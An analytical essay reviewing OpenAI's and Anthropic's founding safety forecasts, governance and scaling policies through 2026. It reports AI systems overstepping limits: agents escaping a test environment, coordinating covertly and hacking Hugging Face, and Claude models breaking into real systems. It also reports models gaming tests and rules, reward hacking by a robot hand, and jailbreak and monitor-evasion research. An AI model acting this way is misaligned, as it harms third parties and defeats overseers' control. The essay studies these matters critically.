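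The first part of this defence is convincing, since OpenAI probably could not have stayed at the frontier without investors, and investors want returns. But the need for capital explains the loss of the caps much better than the loss of control, because OpenAI was ready to give up more control than investors required. In December 2024 it planned to leave the nonprofit with almost no say over the business. The attorneys general then insisted that the nonprofit have considerably more, and OpenAI still raised $122 billion a few months after the restructuring. Anthropic also found buyers for about $81 billion of shares while a trust elected most of its board.

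Critics doubt that the foundation would ever use its remaining control, mainly because the two boards consist almost entirely of the same people. Not For Private Gain found only one director of the foundation who did not also sit on the company's board, and expected there might be as few as two a year later. The foundation's directors can dismiss the company's directors, but they would mostly be dismissing themselves. They must ignore shareholders' interests in safety decisions but also weigh them in other matters, and may have to switch between these duties in a single afternoon. The attorneys general require them to attend annual training on this. Most of the directors must be independent of the company, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

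Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow ownership, the foundation couldn't block a removal alone, because it owns 22.5% and blocking takes more than a third of the votes. The other shareholders would need to be nearly united, and they couldn't succeed without Microsoft, which owns about 23%. The foundation would choose the replacements, so it would not lose control of the board this way. But a director who had just voted to halt a profitable model might reasonably worry about being removed.

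The warrant creates a subtler conflict of interest. The foundation decides whether to delay a model for safety, but it gets its extra shares only if the price rises tenfold in fifteen years, or about 17% a year. A long delay could cost it a fortune that it would otherwise spend on curing diseases. In 2025 OpenAI thus gave the foundation the kind of conflict that Altman's 2015 pay rule was meant to keep away from researchers.

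Some of the safeguards are also weaker than they look. The attorneys general made OpenAI adopt its Charter as the principles by which the company pursues its mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI did not put the Charter's stop-and-assist clause into its certificate of incorporation, so the clause doesn't legally bind the company. The safety committee's exact powers depend partly on a September 2024 document that OpenAI hasn't published.

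The foundation's charitable work has barely begun. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, roughly one four-thousandth of its worth. The comparison is slightly unfair because the foundation received its new stake only two months before the end of the year and can't easily sell the shares. It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but set no timetable when it announced this.

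The foundation's control is not purely formal. Even Not For Private Gain, which still considered the outcome contrary to the charity's mission, called it "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan. On safety, the foundation has real legal powers, and two state governments can make its directors use them. On prices, products, lobbying and the pace of expansion, its control does seem to be only formal, as critics say, because it can act only by replacing the company's directors, most of whom are also its own. The 2023 board had wider powers, yet its attempt to remove Sam Altman failed within a week.

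A stock market listing would put more pressure on the directors. If the safety committee halted a major model after a listing, the share price could fall within minutes, and employees who might once have written to the board could sell their shares instead. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed the first papers for a listing, a week after Anthropic disclosed a similar step. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which is still private, had not chosen a date and warned that "it may be a while" because some of the things it wanted to do would be easier as a private company.

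## Whether safety research would keep pace with capabilities

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model, but that power is useful only if someone can tell whether the model is safe. The founders expected to have largely solved this problem years ago. Their correspondence contains two dated forecasts about safety research, and both were much too optimistic.

### Adversarial examples by the end of August

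On 12 July 2017, Sutskever told Musk at the end of an email asking for more GPUs that OpenAI's defence against adversarial examples was starting to work. He expected to "completely solve the problem" by the end of August, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong, although a person would barely notice the change. The usual attack works like training in reverse. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and calculates how to adjust each pixel to make the network's error larger. The simplest version is

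$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

where $x$ is the original picture, $L$ is the network's error and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change to each number in the picture. A small colour photograph contains about 150,000 numbers. Each one changes too little for anyone to see, but all the changes push the network's answer the same way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this method to make a network label a panda as a gibbon. Sutskever knew the subject well, since he had helped to discover the problem in 2013.

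Eight days after the forecast, Sutskever told Musk in his next update that OpenAI had released a new attack, an adversarial example that fooled a camera "from all angles simultaneously". Anish Athalye, who made it, later tested nine new defences with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported that they broke six of the nine completely and one partly. Most of the defences had only made it harder to calculate which pixel changes would fool the model, without removing the weakness. Sutskever was probably so confident because a defence can look finished when it stops every known attack. But it also has to stop the attacks that people design after reading about it.

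Researchers still have no complete defence. Image classifiers resist small changes much better than they did in 2017, but they still make far more mistakes under attack. Language models have the same weakness, but the attacker changes words instead of pixels. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, and a prompt injection hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

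OpenAI no longer plans on a complete solution. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking several imperfect defences so that an attack has to get through all of them. Sutskever gave himself 50 days, and the wait has passed nine years, at least 68 times as long. His forecast was wrong by far more than any other in the founding record.

### Safety "in broad strokes"

In his January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety "(at least in broad strokes) in the next three years". Those three years ended at the end of January 2021, about a month after Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI.

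If "broad strokes" means a general approach, OpenAI arguably had one before Brockman wrote. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, Altman described the 2017 work on human preferences as "a rudimentary path" to aligning AI with human values. But OpenAI did that work jointly with DeepMind, so "uniquely" was wrong. If "broad strokes" means a method developers could rely on for very capable systems, nobody has one yet, and the delay ratio is at least 2.9.

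OpenAI's plans support the stricter reading. In July 2023, two and a half years after the deadline, it announced a Superalignment team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, who had worked on the human-preferences paper at DeepMind. They worried that humans can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than humans. They planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and run many copies of it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then.

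In December 2023 the team published an experiment on a small version of this problem. A model at the level of GPT-2 stood in for the human supervisor and labelled the training data for GPT-4. On language tasks, the resulting GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its weak supervisor but below its full ability. This was encouraging, though a weak model's mistakes may not resemble the ones people will make when they supervise something cleverer than themselves.

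The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised 20%. On that evidence, OpenAI broke the commitment. The four-year goal runs until July 2027, so it is too early to judge, but OpenAI disbanded the group that was supposed to meet it. OpenAI still believes more intelligent models can help align superintelligence, but concedes that this is "not yet proven".

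### The Charter's case for being in front

OpenAI argued in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It didn't explain why, but the reasoning is fairly easy to infer. The lab that builds the strongest systems decides how to test and release them, while outsiders can only make suggestions. Other developers are also more likely to copy a safety method if they have seen it work in a leading product. OpenAI added in its 2023 plan for AGI that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

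A lab at the front makes other labs go faster, so leading is worthwhile only if the lab gains more safety than it loses by speeding up the race. OpenAI seemed to recognise this in 2023, when it wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase, but it didn't explain how to measure that ratio.

The best test of the argument is learning from human feedback, the most influential idea to come out of the early safety teams. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train a system to do things that people can recognise but can't easily specify. Amodei and Shane Legg were both among the researchers. A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score $r$ that would predict these choices:

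$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, the reward model predicts that the person will choose A about 73% of the time. The robot then practised by trial and error to get high scores from the model, while the person kept comparing new clips. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour.

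The early experiments also showed the method's main weakness. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. The training rewarded whatever a person would approve of, so a convincing imitation was rewarded as much as a real grasp.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. A model trained only to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first had contractors write good answers for the model to imitate. They then had the contractors rank several of the model's own answers, trained a reward model on the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to tune the language model to score well. People preferred the answers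 of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, this reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Ten months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which came out of the same work.

This history partly supports the leadership argument. Human feedback mattered little until someone applied it to a strong language model, and OpenAI had the strongest one. Other major developers then adopted the method, as one would expect if the argument were right. But the original idea did not require a frontier model. Researchers from two rival labs developed it together using simulated robots and Atari games.

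The safety benefit was also hard to separate from the commercial one, because a model that does what its user wants is much easier to sell. ChatGPT spread an alignment method across the industry and pushed Google into the race that Hassabis called "wartime". Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay, arguing that holding it back would at best have hidden what language models could do for a while, and that progress would have been more abrupt once somebody found out. He may be right, since the tuning was so cheap that another lab would probably have tried it before long. The founders wrote about safety as if it had to catch up with capabilities, and they don't seem to have expected a safety technique to start a product boom.

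### From one AGI to a series of releases

OpenAI also changed its mind about what safety researchers should prepare for. It once expected AGI to arrive at "a discontinuous moment", when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that case, researchers can learn little about AGI from present systems, and a lab can only practice by treating weak models as if they were dangerous. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, a lab makes the next system safe by releasing the current one and studying how people use and misuse it. This gives iterative deployment a second purpose, besides letting society adjust to each model.

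Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, liked most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as an example of the old approach. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, Brundage said that the model's staged release was itself iterative deployment, and that the caution had been sensible given what people knew in 2019. Altman's April 2026 account, in which GPT-2 led OpenAI to iterative deployment, is closer to Brundage's version than to OpenAI's.

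Scott Alexander, who had attacked OpenAI's openness in 2015, criticized its iterative deployment in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He argued that a company that believed in gradual release would wait between models until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023, and it was about to announce GPT-4. He thought each release used up time that alignment researchers needed. Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, though he suspected they had overreacted.

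Alexander then tried to make a better case for OpenAI than it had made itself. One argument was that a careful lab might build a lead now and use it later, when there are dangerous systems to study. He answered that nobody had kept a lead, since competitors had matched OpenAI's models within months. Another was that a faster pace might cause an early, frightening accident that persuaded everyone to cooperate while there was still time. He was sceptical of this too, because it required companies and governments to respond well.

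OpenAI has so far been right that capabilities would arrive in steps, and public use has exposed many faults that laboratory tests missed. But a lab can learn from iterative deployment only about models it has released. The most serious incident of 2026 involved models that OpenAI was still testing. That August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve.

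### The stop-and-assist clause

The founders' most unusual safety promise was to stop competing and help a rival if OpenAI was losing the race to AGI. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Two months later, the draft Charter included the stop-and-assist clause, which applied to any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success" within two years. In March 2019 OpenAI went further. Its draft announcement of the capped-profit company said it was willing to merge with such a project even if investors got nothing.

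Alexander thought the clause was a great start but asked who would decide whether the odds were better than even, what counted as AGI and which projects were value-aligned. OpenAI has never answered these questions. The founders' opinion of Hassabis suggests that the last one would be hard to settle, because labs usually form when people conclude that they can't trust the existing ones. The clause also doesn't apply to a lab that thinks it is ahead, and its trigger is unclear when several labs are level. If three labs are equally likely to be first, none has a better-than-even chance of winning, even if all three are nearly certain to build AGI within two years.

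The stop-and-assist clause barely survived the 2025 restructuring. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the company would "publish" the Charter, but the agreement doesn't mention the clause. Not For Private Gain still interprets this as a renewed, though not legally binding, commitment to stop and assist.

Six months later, Altman published new principles without the clause, as Euronews noted. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) observed that the emphasis had moved from the long-term risks of AGI to present social and economic questions. The nearest replacement for the clause is Altman's forecast that OpenAI will at times have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes any further. This covers more situations than the old promise because it applies even when OpenAI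 is ahead. But it doesn't specify what would trigger such cooperation, and OpenAI no longer offers to stop competing.

But the Charter still contains the promise. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm that it still holds to the promise and to describe any preparations for carrying it out. The promise counts as untested and is probably weaker than in 2018.

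### Two pauses in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), but they found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code.

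OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Its agents had been using an internal message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed a server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The software that monitors the models' reasoning wasn't running on these tests, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack.

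On 18 August the company announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It cited the attack and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that the framework had committed it to pausing at this level. OpenAI kept that commitment in a limited way. It stopped part of its work, restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and had to devise safeguards for a model at that level at short notice because the framework didn't yet contain any.

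A second pause followed within weeks. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI was right to stop, but the incident was the second containment failure in three months, and it came after the company had announced stronger safeguards.

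The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives some idea of how much extra compute caution requires. An overhead of 20% is tolerable compared with the hundredfold slowdown that Nick Bostrom had worried about, but monitoring only helps people catch bad behaviour and doesn't make a model less disposed to it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also warned that a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives.

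Anthropic didn't join the August pause and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September, Amodei had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman supported it. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* that Altman thought the labs had to put egos and competition aside. OpenAI then revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Yildirim's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026).

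Alexander had doubted in 2023 that a frightening accident would be followed by talks between rivals, but that is roughly what happened. The accident does seem to have helped, although the labs have slowed down only by weeks so far, and nobody knows whether the cooperation will last. Competition law, which the founders never mention in their published emails, is a further obstacle. It could also complicate the stop-and-assist clause, since two leading labs that merged their efforts would stop competing with each other.

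### How often frontier models misbehave

In August, Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Outside testers have tried to measure misalignment more precisely in models from several companies. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, which it defined as going outside the permitted scope or breaking the rules. No prompt told the models to cheat. Another AI checked the full record of each attempt, but it misses some cases, so the results are minimum figures.

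Every frontier model that AISI tested tried to cheat, according to The Decoder. Some plainly understood the rules, so better instructions probably wouldn't have been enough to stop them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

Gray Swan, a security startup, published comparable rates for newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). It ran AI agents through 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated.

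| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | Musk's AI company | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The strongest models in the table cheated least, so more capable models don't necessarily behave worse. The gap between Google's two models also suggests that a single company can greatly reduce cheating in its models. Musk was the founder most alarmed about AI when the correspondence began, and his company's model cheated in about half its runs.

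These figures should be read with some caution. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and an OpenAI model ranked first. Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Even a low rate can be too high for systems that work in large groups. If 1,200 agents, the number in the July incident, each cheated 0.8% of the time, about ten would cheat on any given task. According to The Decoder, AISI also said that more capable models could do more harm when they cheat and be harder to catch, even if the rate stays constant.

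The problem also occurs outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a nonprofit that evaluates AI, lists 44 real cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and took steps to deceive. The catalogue can't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many tasks went well or how many incidents went unnoticed.

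Outsiders may soon learn more. In February 2023 OpenAI wrote that labs like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR and three other organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### Which of the founders' worries came true

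In the March 2019 draft, OpenAI listed three ways AGI might cause harm. Machines might pursue goals their operators had specified badly, malicious people might subvert deployed systems, or an out-of-control economy might grow without improving human lives.

The worry about badly specified goals has come true in current models, which often pursue the measured result of a task by means their developers prohibited, much as the simulated hand did in 2017. The damage has been limited so far, and none of this shows that a future system would try to take control. But as the founders feared, developers have been unable to eliminate behaviour they did not intend. The worry about malicious use has also come true, since people routinely jailbreak models and use them for fraud and hacking. It is too early to judge the worry about the economy.

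The Charter also raised the concern that late-stage AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The labs are certainly racing, and OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests three days after a crash suggests that its staff felt short of time. But the leading labs have also paused work, delayed releases and started talking to one another. Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance.

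OpenAI's leaders have become more cautious in one important respect. In 2017 Sutskever wanted the best AI results every year and a chance to set the conditions under which AGI would be created. Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026. The founders correctly identified most of the dangers in their first few years but overestimated how quickly they could solve them. They expected to have solved safety in broad strokes by 2021, and their plan barely addressed what to do if the capabilities came first.

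## Anthropic's 2021 strategy as a second test

Anthropic's founders planned for capabilities to come first. Most of them had worked at OpenAI and seen its early forecasts about self-play, robots and money fail, so their strategy is a fair test of whether founders learn from such failures.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early statement of the founders' assumptions. It appeared two years after the company's founding and three months after ChatGPT, when rapid progress was much easier to predict. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also describes the founders' original theory, but from memory, more than five years after they started the company.

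### Scaling

The founders trusted scaling because several of them had measured it. At OpenAI in 2019 they worked out "scaling laws", which relate a model's error to its size, its training data and the compute used. In the resulting paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the error $L$ in predicting text fell with compute $C$ roughly as

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times as much compute therefore cut the error by about 11%. The gain was small for the cost, but it was predictable, so a lab could estimate how good a larger model would be before paying for it. The same group then led the work on GPT-3.

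In 2019 they also thought that five things might each turn out to be a "wall" that stopped progress: handling images and sound, logical reasoning, speed of learning, transfer between tasks, and long-term memory. Anthropic considered the first two overcome by 2023. Long-term memory and speed of learning may still be partial obstacles, since Shane Legg doubted in December 2025 that models could learn a job over time.

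In a footnote to Core Views, Anthropic guessed that the compute used for the largest training runs would grow about 1,000-fold in the five years to March 2028, or fourfold a year. That was far slower than the trend in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, which Amodei had co-written. Epoch AI's figures suggest the guess could be too low or too high, but either error is much smaller than Sutskever's. At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020, the guess would be too low by a factor of 3. Its cost estimates instead suggest the guess was too high. By July 2026, the most expensive run had cost about ten times as much as GPT-4. Allowing for better chips, that means perhaps 40 times the compute, while Anthropic's rate implies about 100 times.

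The forecast of human-level AI is much vaguer. Anthropic gave it a "greater than 10% likelihood" within a decade, which means by March 2033. That wording fits both an 11% chance and a 95% chance, so neither outcome would count much against the forecast.

Anthropic's forecast about AI research itself was more impressive. In 2023, with only early coding models to go on, it expected that using AI to develop AI could make the transition "especially swift". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, but there is also outside evidence. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR studied Anthropic that autumn and found capabilities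 advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

### Whether safety researchers need the best models

Anthropic thought it had to build frontier models to study safety, an argument close to OpenAI's case for technical leadership. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some methods, such as Constitutional AI, need a capable model because the model must understand written principles and use them to criticise and correct its own answers. Researchers also have to see how a method's results change as models grow. Anthropic didn't think renting a rival's model would be enough, because interpretability research and retraining require control of the network itself.

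Outside testers' work suggests that this was partly wrong. AISI and Gray Swan found cheating in frontier models without building any. They needed access to the models, though, and in 2021 founding a lab was probably the only dependable way to get it. Access still depends on the labs' goodwill. METR could share its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

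The best support for the assumption comes from four incidents, disclosed by Anthropic between 30 July and 9 September 2026, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, which do not include a separate one that British government testers reported.

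Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in Mythos 5 was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, and lists models' ability to recognise tests among the limitations of that argument. In the four incidents, the models instead treated the real world as a test. Researchers could not have learned this from a model too weak to break into anything, so the incidents fit the theory that safety work needs frontier models. But only a capable model could have done the damage, which happened during a safety test. Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions, so the problem wasn't unique to Anthropic, though Anthropic had been founded to be more careful than the others.

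### Staying in the race without speeding it up

Anthropic wrote in Core Views that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude once the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use. By holding Claude back, Anthropic gave up a chance to have the first popular chatbot and delayed the AI boom by a few months at most.

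A month after Core Views, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion. The company told investors that its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. This pitch is hard to reconcile with the essay, because if no one can catch the leaders of 2026, a lab that wants any influence after that can't stay behind the frontier.

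Anthropic did become one of them. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new model third on its index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The rest of the forecast looks doubtful so far. Google fell behind but recovered with Gemini 4, and one version briefly led the same index three weeks before Neon. However, the later rounds have hardly begun, and a small lead could grow into a large one if AI keeps speeding up AI research. Anthropic seems to be counting on this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's listing documents, Mowshowitz (2026) describes its core business plan as recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

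Critics think Anthropic broke a promise. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models and not push the frontier. Anthropic later described Claude 3 Opus and its successors as advancing the frontier, and according to the post it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. Core Views contains no such promise, but it commits Anthropic to "make every effort" to avoid accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies and warns against falling so far behind that safety research suffers. On the written record, Anthropic has kept its policy of not publishing capabilities work. It told METR that its redactions aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Private statements by the founders are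 harder to assess without documents.

Anthropic's strategy assumed that a commercial lab at the front could avoid speeding up the race, and that assumption has failed. Amodei now concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly. Publishing less doesn't help much when every strong release gives competitors a target and investors a reason to fund those competitors. In *Anthropic*, an undated note on Core Views, Matuschak objected that the essay didn't discuss the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom would gain a great deal from going faster. The criticism was fair, and the omission was surprising from people who had just watched commercial pressure change OpenAI.

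### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In *Core Views*, Anthropic said it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment six months later, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the commitment as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

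The policy consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in later. The table follows the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

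| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; a reasoned case replaces preset tests; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
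| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, with company plans separate from recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; confirms that Anthropic may pause voluntarily |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The company's trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff see unredacted reports, but Anthropic must disclose redactions |

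Anthropic kept the promise the first time it mattered. In May 2025 it could no longer rule out that its models would help with biological weapons, so it activated ASL-3, including classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. It loosened the security standard in the same month. It reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would hardly change that. The argument is sensible, but the timing was convenient. Earlier lapses were minor. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists some from the first year, such as a round of tests that finished three days late and other tests that omitted basic techniques for getting the best out of a model.

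Version 3.0 was a much bigger retreat. Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise and now distinguishes what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its capability thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials didn't help much, because stronger models were out by the time the trials finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and the highest levels of security might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable states "currently not possible".

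These are good reasons, and some of them were foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic had wrongly assumed that the world would see the danger by the time the hard requirements applied, and that governments would then help. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that Claude had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, which would have triggered new obligations under the old policy. Anthropic said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. The commitment therefore counts as withdrawn, shortly before it would have become difficult to keep.

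Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither promise applies when the race is close and one of those competitors lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic expected this situation in 2023, when it warned about competitive races.

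The threshold for AI research has also kept changing, and is now roughly a doubling in the rate of progress. If compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, and that both statements can be true. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold with the models it had in July, but agreed that the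 risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This seems to go beyond Anthropic's policy, whose promises about competitors don't appear to require a pause when rivals are so close. But pausing releases doesn't by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally, and internal use is what speeds up the research.

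GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* partly supported the rewrite, preferring honesty about constraints to promises that Anthropic wouldn't keep, but warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. One of the people who developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with METR in 2023 recalled, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that an original aim had been to make developers hurry with safety work, since a missing safeguard would block the next model. Anthropic now relies on public goals to create that urgency. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met one of them almost three months early, in October 2026, by completing an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. However, Anthropic chooses these goals and mostly grades its own progress on them.

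### Whether other labs followed

Anthropic hoped to start what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy good practices out of self-interest. It encourages this partly through recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

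The record on safety policies mostly supports him. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, and laws in California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish something similar. Being first with a worked example presumably helped, but Anthropic can't claim all the credit, because the British government was also asking labs for safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

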